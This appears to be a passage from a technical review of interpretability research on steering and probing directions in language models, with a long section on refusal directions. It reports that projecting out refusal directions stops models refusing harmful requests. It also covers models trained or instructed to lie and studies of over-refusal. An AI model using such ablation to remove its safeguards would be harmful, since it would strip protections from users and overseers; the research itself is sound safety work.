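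The separation between the best reading and steering directions held up much better. It appeared in all six combinations with matched texts, and in 59 of 60 when the experiment was repeated at ten depths in each model. The directions counted as separated if those statistically tied for best at steering extended further toward the mean difference than those statistically tied for best at reading. This rule allows the two sets to overlap somewhat, but in 55 of the 59 cases they did not overlap at all. The one failure was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer at all. Rotating the activation instead of adding to it gave the same ordering in the four combinations where the rotation could reach the side-effect budget.

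A simple model explains most of the steering curve. Suppose only the part of the push that lies along Δμ affects the behavior. Then, if S is the steering effect and a is the strength at which a direction reaches the budget,

S(λ)/S(Δμ) ≈ (a(λ)/a(Δμ)) · cos(w(λ), Δμ)

Near the probing end, the cosine is only 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allows a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as for the mean difference. The predicted curves correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 or higher in all six cases. For sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, however, intermediate directions steered more than predicted (1.29 and 1.51 at 100τ, against predictions of 1.12 and 1.19), so a component orthogonal to Δμ also steers sentiment in these two models.

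In Gemma, the mean difference barely distinguishes true answers from false ones (AUROC 0.596) or positive reviews from negative ones (0.631), yet adding it shifts the output in the intended direction. Screening candidate steering vectors by probe accuracy would have rejected it.

The gap was smaller for a third concept, "unknown". Sadeghi and Becker steered the models toward it on PopQA, a set of factual questions, with "I don't know" as a permitted answer. On questions that a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, the mean difference raised abstention by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18, and a random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1. The probe direction was therefore less effective for steering than the mean difference in LLaMA, but nearly as effective in the other two models.

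### Carrying directions from one model to another

Steering vectors and probes also have to be translated between models differently. A direction from model A has no meaning in model B until we relate the two models' activations, so Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit a linear map M from A to B and another, N, from B to A. A steering vector δ is a displacement, so it becomes Mδ in B. A probe w scores an activation by taking its dot product with w. To score an activation h of model B, we first map it to A, which gives w·(Nh) = (Nᵀw)·h, so the probe becomes Nᵀw in B.

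Probes translated this way kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Translated mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect, and in 11 of 12 cases (six ordered pairs of models, two concepts) the probe kept a larger share. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because AUROC changes little near its ceiling. On a scale without a ceiling, the probe kept a larger share in only 9 of the 12 cases. The cases also come from just three models, and the maps fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, which may account for some of the lost steering. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance.

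The choice of translation rule had a clearer effect. When they translated Gemma's mean differences into the other two models as displacements, the results had 62–81% of the effect of those models' own vectors. When they translated the same mean differences as if they were probes, the figure was between −13% and 7%. This fits the distinction Yao and colleagues draw between displacements and probes.

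### Truth probes and what the model uses

In *Truth Is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements combines a general truth direction with one that is sensitive to whether a statement is affirmative or negated (recounted in Jayabahu, *The Truth Was Never Gone*, 2026). Suppose that, in these two coordinates, true and false affirmative statements sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and true and false negated ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For affirmative statements alone, the difference between the true and false means points along (1, 1), and every negated statement scores zero on that direction. With all four points, the difference points along (1, 0), which separates true statements from false ones. The truth-related variation spans two dimensions, but one direction is enough to read out truth.

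In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of the general truth direction affect the output of Gemma-2-9B. They instructed the model to judge factual statements deceptively, answering "True" or "False". At layer 20, the direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Projecting it out at that layer flipped 18% of the answers, so the model depends on it, but most answers stayed the same even though the direction separates true from false almost perfectly.

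To break the direction down, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary, here 16,384 directions. They ranked the features in two ways: by how closely each one aligned with the probe, and by how sensitive the margin between "True" and "False" was to it. The two lists had only 2 features in common among their top 16, and 12 among their top 100. Subtracting features from the activations then gave these results:

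| Features removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| 54 high on both lists | 27% |
| 16 high on both lists | 13% |
| Equal-sized set, high on the probe's list only | 6% |
| Equal-sized random set | 1% |

The headline gap between 27% and 6% partly reflects how many shared features Tiwari and colleagues removed. When they removed 16 features from either group, the shared features flipped about twice as many answers as the most probe-aligned ones. The gap was narrower still on a held-out half of the data (12.2% for shared features, 8.5% for probe-aligned features and 1.0% for random features). The 16 shared features made up 5.7% of the activation's length and the 16 most probe-aligned features made up 13.9%, so a larger disturbance does not explain the shared features' greater effect.

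Removing the shared features changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These features support the answer "True", and removing them did not make the model honest.

Tiwari and colleagues also chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, which depends on how strongly a feature fires as well as how well it aligns with the probe's weights. This set flipped 17.6% of answers, more than the 16 shared features did, and also shifted the probe's score the most. This result counts against a sharp division between features that the probe reads and features that the model uses. The probe contained information about what drives the answer, but a feature's alignment with its weights alone was a poor guide to which features matter for it.

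### A perfect readout that hardly steers

Jayabahu studied a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same with allies and opposite with rivals, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could be tracking either one. Reward training had taught the model, Gemma-2-9B, to lie to every rival. On rival conversations, the ally-trained probe ranked the true bit almost perfectly backwards at the final layer (AUROC 0.006), while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

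Steering along this second, perfect readout did nothing at small doses. Jayabahu added it at layer 32, at up to about 8.6% of the typical length of an activation, and the reward-trained model still gave no truthful answers to rivals. That model gave none before steering either, so the test could only have shown an increase. In a second Gemma, which lied because of an instruction, the rate of truthful answers to rivals could have risen or fallen, but it stayed between 21% and 23% over an eightfold range of doses.

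Larger pushes gave mixed results. In the reward-trained Gemma, a push 1.35 times the length of a typical activation made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In the instructed Gemma, when the true bit was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% as the push went from strongly negative to strongly positive. Pushing along the ally-trained direction instead moved the share from 16% to 93%. At layer 24, both directions controlled the answer completely once the push was nearly as long as the activation. A reward-trained Qwen2.5-14B reached 100% with a push 1.09 times the activation's length along the ally-trained direction, but only 57% with a push twice as long along the better readout.

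So the direction that detected the truth less accurately usually steered the model more strongly. One plausible reason is that it tracks the answer the model is about to give, which is closer to the output than the fact itself. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it applied the same push in every conversation, and a general preference for answering "1" would produce the same pattern. When Jayabahu projected out the mixed-trained direction, behavior did not change, but a new probe still recovered the true bit perfectly from what remained. Because the ablation left the information in place, we cannot infer from the unchanged behavior whether the model uses it.

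### Would a better probe or another geometry close the gap?

In Sadeghi and Becker's family of directions, the ones that detected best steered worse than ones that detected less well, so choosing a more accurate probe would often have made steering worse. High accuracy on familiar data also did not establish what a probe was detecting. In Jayabahu's game, two probes that were both perfect on held-out ally conversations scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations.

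Readability does help predict which behaviors can be steered. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared 36 datasets on Llama 2-7B-Chat and found that steering was more reliable where examples with and without the behavior were better separated along the steering direction. The paper compared different behaviors, each with its own mean difference, so its result does not imply that the best-separating direction for a given behavior is also the best one to add.

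Sometimes a direction chosen for detection also steers very well. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) took the principal component of the activations that best separated English from Chinese and added it at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, at five times the average gap between the languages. This raised the share of Chinese characters in the output from zero to 99%, while random vectors of the same length produced 3%. A principal component is a direction of large variation, so it probably lies closer to the mean difference than a covariance-adjusted probe does. The result shows that one axis can both detect and steer, but Srivastav did not search for a better steering direction, so it may not be the best at both.

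The more serious reply is about geometry. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, accept that adding a probe to an activation is a mistake of type, and propose converting it first. Their setting is a vector h that determines the model's output probabilities directly, with the probability of word y proportional to exp(h·γ_y), where γ_y is that word's output vector. They map h to φ(h), the average output vector under the model's own predictions, and add the probe w there:

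φ(h′) = φ(h) + tw

They prove that, if a solution exists, this "dual steering" reaches a given probe score with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original predictions. If the concept also separates cleanly from everything else in the output distribution, dual steering changes the rest as little as possible. In one example, Gemma-3-4B is about to continue a sentence with "maintain" or "operate", and the probe is for third-person verbs. Adding the probe directly shifts probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way, whereas dual steering moves it straight to "maintains" and "operates".

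This makes the probe direction w usable for steering, but the steering vector is no longer fixed. For a small step t, h changes by approximately t·C(h)⁻¹w, where C(h) is the covariance of the output vectors under the model's current predictions. Because C(h) varies with the context, one probe direction produces a different displacement in each context, and these displacements can span many dimensions.

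The causal inner product of Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), which makes reading and steering agree at the last layer, uses one fixed conversion instead. Any inner product of the form x·My turns a probe w into the displacement M⁻¹w. For example, if M⁻¹ is the within-class covariance Σ, the Fisher discriminant Σ⁻¹Δμ becomes exactly Δμ. A suitable inner product can therefore make the two directions agree, but it does so by changing the vector that one adds. Sadeghi and Becker tested directions only in the ordinary geometry of the residual stream, so their results do not contradict the theory. But the best steering direction in their experiments changed with the concept, the layer and the texts, which makes it doubtful that one conversion will work everywhere. Neither theory provides a proven conversion for the middle layers, where they and Jayabahu steered.

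## Refusal: many directions, one control

Refusal of harmful requests is the best-known behavior that researchers have attributed to a single direction in a model's activations. They have since found many different directions that make a model refuse when added. Some of these also stop refusals when projected out, but many do not.

### What the single-direction claim established

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed many candidate directions, each a difference in mean activation between harmful and harmless instructions, and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing other behavior least. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga. Projecting it out lowered the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests, nearly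 all of which the models had previously refused. Arditi and colleagues call the direction "necessary and sufficient" for refusal.

For these models and prompts, the experiment puts both causal counts at about one. It shows that a direction with these effects exists, and Arditi and colleagues describe the paper as more of an existence proof than a study of how best to find that direction. It does not rule out other directions with the same effects. It also does not show that one direction represents refusal, because Arditi and colleagues chose the vector for its effect on behavior and did not measure how many directions the activations of refused prompts span.

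The refusal direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, since the prompts used to find it differ in harmfulness as well as in the model's response. *Minionese* (2026) describes later work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that separated the two. They found one direction, measured within the instruction, that tracks harmfulness and another, measured after the instruction, that tracks refusal. A model can still represent a request as harmful when it does not refuse.

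There is good evidence that the effect is specific to particular directions. In *EmoRSS* (2026), a study of excessive refusals, steering along a refusal direction changed refusal rates more than the matching random controls did.

Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether using more than one direction improves control. From 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they extracted subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a single direction induced refusal almost as well as adding any vector from the larger subspaces, and projecting out a single direction was enough to suppress refusals of harmful prompts.

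The directions came from three methods: clustering the activation differences, singular value decomposition, and principal component analysis, which subtracts the average difference first. All three gave reliable control in Qwen, but only the first two did in Llama. Principal component analysis was the most likely of the three to fail, because subtracting the average removes any shift that all the pairs share. The methods that worked produced different directions with comparable effects, so a causal count of one does not mean that only one direction works.

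### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for whole regions of such directions. They required two things of a refusal direction. Adding more of it should make refusal steadily more likely, and projecting it out should stop refusals of harmful prompts without changing the model's behavior on harmless ones. They then used gradient-based optimization to find N orthogonal unit vectors b₁, …, b_N such that every direction in the set

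{λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N : all λᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero}

has both properties. They call this set a concept cone. It is smaller than the subspace that the same vectors span, because the coefficients cannot be negative. The subspace also contains −b₁, which would work against refusal when added.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and projecting out each one separately. As the dimension grew, the weakest of the sampled directions became much less effective, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell considerably beyond four dimensions. Whether a model counts as having a five-dimensional cone therefore depends on how weak a direction in the cone is allowed to be. Larger models supported larger cones, possibly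 because their residual streams are wider (5,120 dimensions in Qwen2.5-14B, against 1,536 in Qwen2.5-1.5B).

The dimension of a cone counts alternative directions, each of which can control refusal by itself, not directions that must all be removed, like those in the toy system with three triggers. A five-dimensional cone is therefore compatible with needing only one direction to induce refusal and only one to remove it.

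A cone can even arise when refusal depends on only one direction. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component of its activation along a direction d exceeds 75% of the usual value for harmful prompts. If that component is a, and another direction r has a cosine of c with d, then projecting out r lowers the component to

a(1 − c²)

Removing any direction r whose cosine with d is at least 0.5 therefore reduces the component along d to 75% or less, which stops the refusal. The squared cosines of orthogonal directions with d cannot sum to more than 1, so at most four orthogonal directions can each have a cosine of 0.5. Every nonzero combination of these four with nonnegative coefficients also has a cosine of at least 0.5, so they form a four-dimensional cone. Among any five orthogonal directions, at least one has a squared cosine of 0.2 or less. Removing that direction leaves at least 80% of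 the component, and the model still refuses.

In this example, the size of the cone depends on the model's threshold, and the weakest directions fail first as the cone grows. The measured cones follow the same pattern. Real models may still work differently, but the match means that a cone of several dimensions is not enough evidence for several mechanisms.

### Orthogonal directions can still affect each other

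To argue for several mechanisms, one would want directions that do not work through each other. Orthogonality may seem to guarantee this. If r and s are at right angles, then projecting out s leaves x·r unchanged:

r·(x − (x·s)s) = r·x

But this holds only at the point of the edit. Later layers compute new outputs from the edited activation, and these outputs may have a different component along r.

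Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means and tested whether the two directions affect each other. On 128 harmful instructions, they measured how closely the activations at every layer aligned with each direction, with and without the other projected out. Removing either direction reduced the activations' alignment with the other in later layers. Removing the orthogonal direction can therefore suppress refusal partly by weakening the difference-in-means component in those layers.

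They therefore propose a stricter criterion, representational independence. Let xₗ be the activation at layer l in a normal run, and xₗ⁽⁻ˢ⁾ the activation at that layer when s is projected out throughout the run. Two directions r and s are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at each of them,

cos(xₗ, r) = cos(xₗ⁽⁻ˢ⁾, r) and cos(xₗ, s) = cos(xₗ⁽⁻ʳ⁾, s)

In practice they made these differences small rather than exactly zero, and only over the first 90% of layers. They found several directions in sequence, each nearly independent of the difference in means and of the others. Projecting out any one of them reduced refusals more than projecting out a random direction, but each new direction had a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference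 in means. Removing several differences in means, taken from different layers, did not increase the effect in this way.

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. Their results rule out the idea that all these directions work by changing the difference in means, but the directions could still share a common endpoint. In the example with a single direction d, two orthogonal directions can each carry part of the signal, and removing one leaves the other unaffected as long as the removed part is small compared with the whole activation. Removing both lowers the component along d more than removing one. Representational independence tests whether two directions influence each other, so it cannot detect a later step that adds them together.

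The search may also have favored similar directions. Wollschläger and colleagues note that they optimized every direction toward the same target responses, which could have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

These experiments all concern refusals of harmful requests, but models also decline requests for other reasons. Joad and colleagues compared eleven categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9b-it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat. Seven concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. One of these seven comes from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). The other four cover incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer, tasks the model cannot do, and requests that treat the model as a person.

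Joad and colleagues computed a difference in means for each category and compared the resulting directions in Gemma. The cosines between pairs of directions range from −0.06 to 0.92, with a median of 0.57. The paper describes typical cosines as 0.4 to 0.6, but only 18 of the 55 pairs fall in that range, while 26 are higher and 11 are lower. The directions form two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for the other four categories. Sampling noise does not explain the differences, since directions from separate samples of the same category had average cosines of at least 0.95.

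Two refusal directions can have a cosine near 0.5 even if their categories share nothing except their distance from the harmless prompts. This is because ten of the eleven directions subtract the same average over harmless prompts. If the averages for two refusal categories and the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5. Comparing this cosine with that of two random directions, which are almost orthogonal in a space of thousands of dimensions, can therefore overstate how much the categories share.

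The directions could also reflect what the prompts are about. Joad and colleagues sorted the prompts into 18 subject areas and found that every refusal category covered many of them. They also rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. In one test, they recomputed the safety direction from prompts rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities. When they steered with the new direction, refusals that cited the model's limitations rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites toward safety had smaller effects (from 26 to between 30 and 33), and two other rewrites had none. The directions carry some information about the reason for refusing, but the experiment does not cleanly separate that reason from the content of the prompts.

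Although the directions differ, adding them had very similar effects. The test set had 100 prompts that called for refusal and 100 that did not, and a classifier judged whether each response was a refusal. In Gemma, all eleven directions raised refusal to 92–100% and over-refusal to 93–100%. Results were similar in Llama and Qwen, except for the direction from incomplete requests. In Llama, that direction raised refusal to only 65% and over-refusal to 70%. In Qwen, refusal was 50% and over-refusal 47%, about the same as the test set's intended starting point of 50%.

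The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse. Joad and colleagues had a language model sort 25 steered responses per direction by the reason given. The table shows the most common reason for each of the four categories outside safety and policy, with its share of responses.

| Direction from | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as a person | Inability, 100% | Safety, 48% | Safety, 64% |
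| Incomplete requests | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
| Questions with no determinate answer | Inability, 92% | Safety, 48% | Inability, 80% |
| Tasks the model cannot do | Inability, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Inability, 84% |

In all three models, each of the seven safety and policy directions mostly produced refusals on safety grounds. When Gemma was steered along the "person" direction and asked how to steal money from an old woman, it answered that it was only an AI and could not act in the world. When it was steered along the "incomplete" direction, it replied that it did not understand.

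Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all act as the same one-dimensional control over whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in how they make it refuse. The causal count therefore depends on how the behavior is defined. One direction is enough to induce refusal, but if the definition includes the reason the model gives, choosing between the kinds of refusal takes more than one.

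### Does strong steering hide the differences?

Once a model refuses everything, all steering vectors look alike. The main comparison in Gemma used a strength of 100, at which both rates were close to their ceiling. At a strength of 10, every direction had already met or nearly met Joad and colleagues' target of 90% refusal. Results for weaker steering are therefore a better test.

| Strength in Gemma | Refusal, seven safety and policy directions | Over-refusal, same directions | Refusal, other four directions | Over-refusal, same directions |
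|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93–97% | 21–29% | 89–95% | 20–24% |
| 30 | 95–99% | 56–82% | 91–96% | 38–40% |
| 60 | 99–100% | 96–100% | 94–100% | 47–71% |
| 100 | 100% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 88–97% |

At a strength of 30, over-refusal ranges from 38% to 82%, so the directions are not interchangeable at equal strength. But they may differ only in the strength they need to produce the same effects. If so, directions with equal over-refusal rates should also have equal refusal rates. Six directions, three from each cluster, had over-refusal rates of 65–71% at a strength of either 30 or 60. Their refusal rates were all between 95% and 100%, which is consistent with this explanation. The test is weak, however, because refusal was near its ceiling at every strength.

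Llama at a strength of 1 is a better test because neither rate is near its ceiling. Over-refusal was almost the same for all eleven directions (30–34%), but refusal ranged from 46% to 60%. Without steering, over-refusal was 26% and refusal was 44%. The direction from incomplete requests raised over-refusal by 4 points and refusal by 2, while the direction from crime assistance raised them by 5 and 16. With 100 prompts in each group, small differences could be chance, but a gap of 14 points in refusal suggests that the trade-off does depend on the direction.

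The starting point of these curves is also uncertain. Joad and colleagues built the test set so that each unsteered model would refuse half of each group, but the measured rates for unsteered Llama were 44% and 26%. In Gemma, over-refusal at a strength of 10 was well below the 50% expected without steering, which is odd because steering toward refusal should raise the rate.

The "one control" reading holds in a weaker form. Nearly all the directions cause refusal when applied strongly enough, and in Gemma they could differ mostly in potency. In Llama, at moderate strength, some directions distinguish better than others between prompts that call for refusal and prompts that do not.

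### Removing refusals gives a different picture

Projection has no adjustable strength, so it separates the directions much more sharply. Joad and colleagues report two tests, and their main text and summary table seem to contradict each other because each uses a different test.

According to the main text, projecting out a safety direction nearly eliminates refusals in the safety and policy categories but leaves about 30–50% of refusals in the other four categories. These figures come from a separate test set for each category, each containing 47 prompts that Gemma had refused. After the projection, Gemma still refused 0–15% of prompts in the seven safety and policy categories and 34–45% in the other four. The test reused Gemma's prompts for Llama and Qwen without checking that those models had refused them, so it does not measure how much the projection changed those two models' behavior.

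The summary table reports results on a common pool of prompts that covers all eleven categories and wasn't used to estimate any direction. There, the safety direction stopped only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals. The different prompts are unlikely to explain the gap between this result and the first test's, since both tests cover the same categories. The first test probably also used a different safety direction. Another direction from the same source dataset, WildGuardMix, stopped 95.7% of Gemma's safety and policy refusals on the common pool, close to the average for those categories in the first test.

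The next table gives the share of refusals that each kind of direction stopped on the common pool.

| Direction projected out | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a single category, lowest to highest | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0–14.1% |
| Sampled evenly across categories, mean of five samples | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Listed as "mixed" in the summary | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |
| The same, safety and policy refusals only | 92.4% | 78.9% | 96.9% |
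| The same, other refusals only | 75.7% | 52.2% | 40.6% |

Joad and colleagues' detailed results do not support their description of the 69.5–87.1% figures as the effect of a direction estimated from an even sample of all eleven categories. They take these figures as evidence of a shared component. The figure for Qwen matches the result for a direction estimated from WildGuardMix alone, and those for Llama and Gemma match the best of five directions estimated from a more selective choice of prompts. Directions estimated from even samples averaged only 35.0–45.8%, and in Qwen they ranged from 16.8% to 63.8% depending on the sample.

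The results still show that each model has a single direction that affects most refusals across categories, but not that mixing categories makes a direction general. Even the best direction is much less effective outside safety and policy, particularly in Gemma, where one direction nearly accounts for safety refusals but not for refusals of impossible or unclear requests.

The Llama figures may be too high. They were measured on a pool containing prompts that Qwen had refused, some of which Llama would have answered without any intervention. This would also explain why no direction in Llama scored below 14%.

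Single-category directions did worse in Gemma than "transfer poorly" suggests. The hate-speech direction stopped only 0.6% of Gemma's safety and policy refusals, a group that includes refusals of hate speech. Yet adding the same direction made Gemma refuse every prompt in the test set. In Qwen, the XSTest direction stopped 73.5% of refusals, so one category's direction did generalize there.

The example with a single direction d shows how a direction can be good at inducing refusal but poor at removing it. A direction with a cosine of 0.5 with d induces refusal as well as d does if we add a vector twice as long. Projecting that direction out leaves 75% of the component along d, and the projection can't be scaled up to compensate. If the model refuses whenever more than, say, half of the component remains, many directions will induce refusal but only those close to d will stop it. This cannot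 be the full explanation, because two directions from WildGuardMix had very different effects in Gemma even though directions from separate samples of that dataset were nearly parallel.

### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues use sparse autoencoder features (16,384 per layer in Gemma) to explain why the steering effects are similar. For each category, they ranked the features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on harmless ones the model answered.

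They then averaged the directions of the ten top-ranked features in each category and steered with the result. At the highest strength in Gemma, this raised refusal to 71–100% and over-refusal to 65–100%, while random sets of features had much weaker effects. The results matched those of ordinary steering less closely in Llama, where the crime-assistance features made the model refuse 98% of the harmless prompts but only 59% of those that called for refusal. The top-ranked features also reconstructed the difference-in-means directions well, with average cosines of 0.85 to 0.97.

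In this account, each category's direction is a sum of a shared core and a specialized tail:

rᵢ = core + tailᵢ

A strong push along any rᵢ activates the core and makes the model refuse, while the tail shapes the wording. If the tails are orthogonal to the core and to each other, and each is as long as the core, any two directions have a cosine of 0.5. The equilateral triangle has the same cosine, but its "core" is only the shared step away from the average harmless prompt, so the cosines do not show whether the core is related to refusal.

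The evidence for the core comes from overlap between the top 1,000 features of each category. Joad and colleagues count 878, 893 and 882 features common to all eleven lists at the three layers they studied. These figures conflict with their pairwise counts, in which some pairs of lists share only 787, 767 and 731 features at the same layers. Features common to all eleven lists cannot outnumber those common to any two. Even the lower figures would be a large overlap, but there is no baseline for how much such lists overlap when the behaviors are unrelated. Using the same harmless prompts for most categories also increases the overlap.

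The tail is small by this measure. At the middle of the three layers, three categories each had between 43 and 87 features that appeared in no other list, and the other eight each had ten or fewer. The labels for individual features are not very stable. A language model described one feature, based on the prompts that activated it most, as requests with missing input on the combined data and as requests for malware on the crime prompts.

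A shared core would explain why steering is so uniform, and steering with ten features gives causal evidence that the top-ranked features affect refusal. But the overlap figures cover the top 1,000 features, and Joad and colleagues did not test most of these by intervention, so we don't yet know how many of the features that drive refusal are common to all categories.

### Refusals on instruction and refusals by mistake

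A model can also refuse harmless questions because it was instructed to refuse everything. Wang and colleagues found that the subspaces from safety refusals did little to suppress these instructed refusals. They then extracted new subspaces from pairs of responses, a refusal and an answer, to the same harmless question. Even with five dimensions, these subspaces did not give reliable control. In Llama, control leveled off after three dimensions with one extraction method, but projecting out the subspace did not suppress refusals. In Qwen, projecting out the subspace changed refusals but also made many responses incoherent.

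Wang and colleagues read this as a sign that instructed refusal has a much richer geometry, but the failure of five chosen directions does not show that more than five are necessary. They may have chosen the wrong directions, since they measured activations at the end of completed responses, where the difference may reflect the text of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. Control in Llama also stopped improving before it became effective, which suggests that the subspace was missing the relevant directions, not just that it had too few.

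The evidence on over-refusal is about representation. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless tasks with sensitive content, such as translating a sentence about making chlorine gas. They counted the principal components needed to capture 80% of the variance in activations, separately for over-refusals and for refusals of harmful requests. Over-refusals needed considerably more components through the middle layers.

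Some of these components probably describe tasks. The component count applies to the activations themselves, not to differences between refused and answered prompts, so it includes other variation among the prompts. In the same model, activations clustered by task, and over-refused prompts lay close to answered prompts from the same task. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separated clusters, separation by task peaked at 0.45, while separation by response within a task peaked at 0.17.

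A second measure comes closer to counting refusal directions. Maskey and colleagues computed a separate direction for each task and measured how much of the set the best single direction captures.

| Model | Harmful-request refusals | Over-refusals | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% | 4.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 |

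The gap is large only in Llama. In the other two models, over-refusal is nearly as one-dimensional as refusal of harmful requests. The samples were also small, with 48 over-refusals in the original Llama experiment and 233 in an extended set with more tasks.

The similarity between the directions for over-refusal and other refusals also varies. Maskey and colleagues found that the cosine between the two average directions was 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma-3. Joad and colleagues made a similar comparison in Gemma-2, between harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it refused, each measured against harmless prompts that it answered. They found an average cosine of only about 0.10. The studies used different models and prompts, so their results do not contradict each other, but they do not establish how similar the two directions are in general.

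Maskey and colleagues distinguish representational linearity (one direction summarizes the activations well) from causal linearity (removing one direction changes the behavior). They argue that over-refusal in Llama has neither. Their causal claim is weaker. Projecting out the direction for harmful requests lowered refusals of those requests from 65% to 20% and over-refusals from 55% to 25%, so the direction clearly affects both. They count this as a failure because the useful refusals fell more than the mistaken ones, but that shows only that the direction is not selective.

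Task-dependent steering did better. It eliminated over-refusals in the test, but it also reduced refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 30%, when it was meant to leave them unchanged. This result is evidence that selective control of over-refusal needs more than one fixed vector, though it comes from a single run on one model.

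## What instruction tuning changes in three model families

A chat model starts as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning turns it into an assistant and teaches it to refuse some requests. Nakamura compared three chat models with their base models, measuring the effective rank of the change in activations and the number of directions that have to be removed before refusals stop. Gemma had the highest effective rank but needed the fewest directions removed.

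The pairs were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each with its instruction-tuned version. Nakamura ran both models of each pair on 200 harmful requests, about cybercrime, weapons, fraud and similar subjects, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. At each layer, the differences form a matrix with one column per request:

M = [h_tuned(x₁) − h_base(x₁), …, h_tuned(x₂₀₀) − h_base(x₂₀₀)]

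This matrix covers everything that changed between the two models, not only their safety training.

### Separating training from formatting

A chat model normally receives its input in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. A base model normally receives plain text. If one compares the two models in their usual formats, the difference has two parts:

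tuned(template) − base(plain) = [tuned(template) − base(template)] + [base(template) − base(plain)]

The second bracket involves only the base model, so it doesn't measure any effect of training. To separate the two effects, Nakamura ran both models in both formats and built four versions of the matrix. The table gives the number of components that capture 95% of each version's squared size. These counts are averaged over layers and converted from shares of the stream's width.

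| Version | How one computes it | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Tuned model in template, minus base model on plain text | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| Template-controlled | Tuned model in template, minus base model in template | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Within the tuned model | Tuned model in template, minus tuned model on plain text | 54 | 60 | 40 |
| Difference-in-differences | Template-controlled change, minus its average on 200 benign questions | 41 | 43 | 59 |

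Matching the template lowers the effective rank by a factor of 3.9 in Llama, 2.0 in Gemma and 2.2 in Qwen. If the template had shifted every prompt equally, it would normally have lowered the naive rank by enlarging the common shift, unless it happened to cancel the shift from training. The effect of formatting must therefore vary from prompt to prompt. One likely reason is that a template always ends in the same tokens, whereas plain text ends in the last word of the request.

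Template control does not remove every effect of formatting, because the base model has not learned to use the template and learning to use it is part of instruction tuning. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes chat-specific behavior as often concentrated at template tokens. Nakamura attributes the shift that remains on all prompts to formatting, but it could equally be the general change from continuing a text to answering a user. The four matrices are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

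### Why subtracting the mean changes the count

With the template matched, the effective rank is 12 to 17. When Nakamura subtracted the average column first, the effective rank rose to 78 in Llama, 76 in Gemma and 80 in Qwen. The subtraction removes a large shift that all the requests share, as in the earlier example with a 96% common shift.

In the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, one component captured 80% of the squared size, but capturing 90% took four to six on average. So suppose the common shift makes up 85% of the squared size. Without centering, reaching 95% requires the other components to capture only 10 of the remaining 15 points, or two-thirds of the variation between requests, whereas after centering, the components must capture 95% of that variation. The last part of the variation is spread thinly over many directions, so the number of components needed rises steeply.

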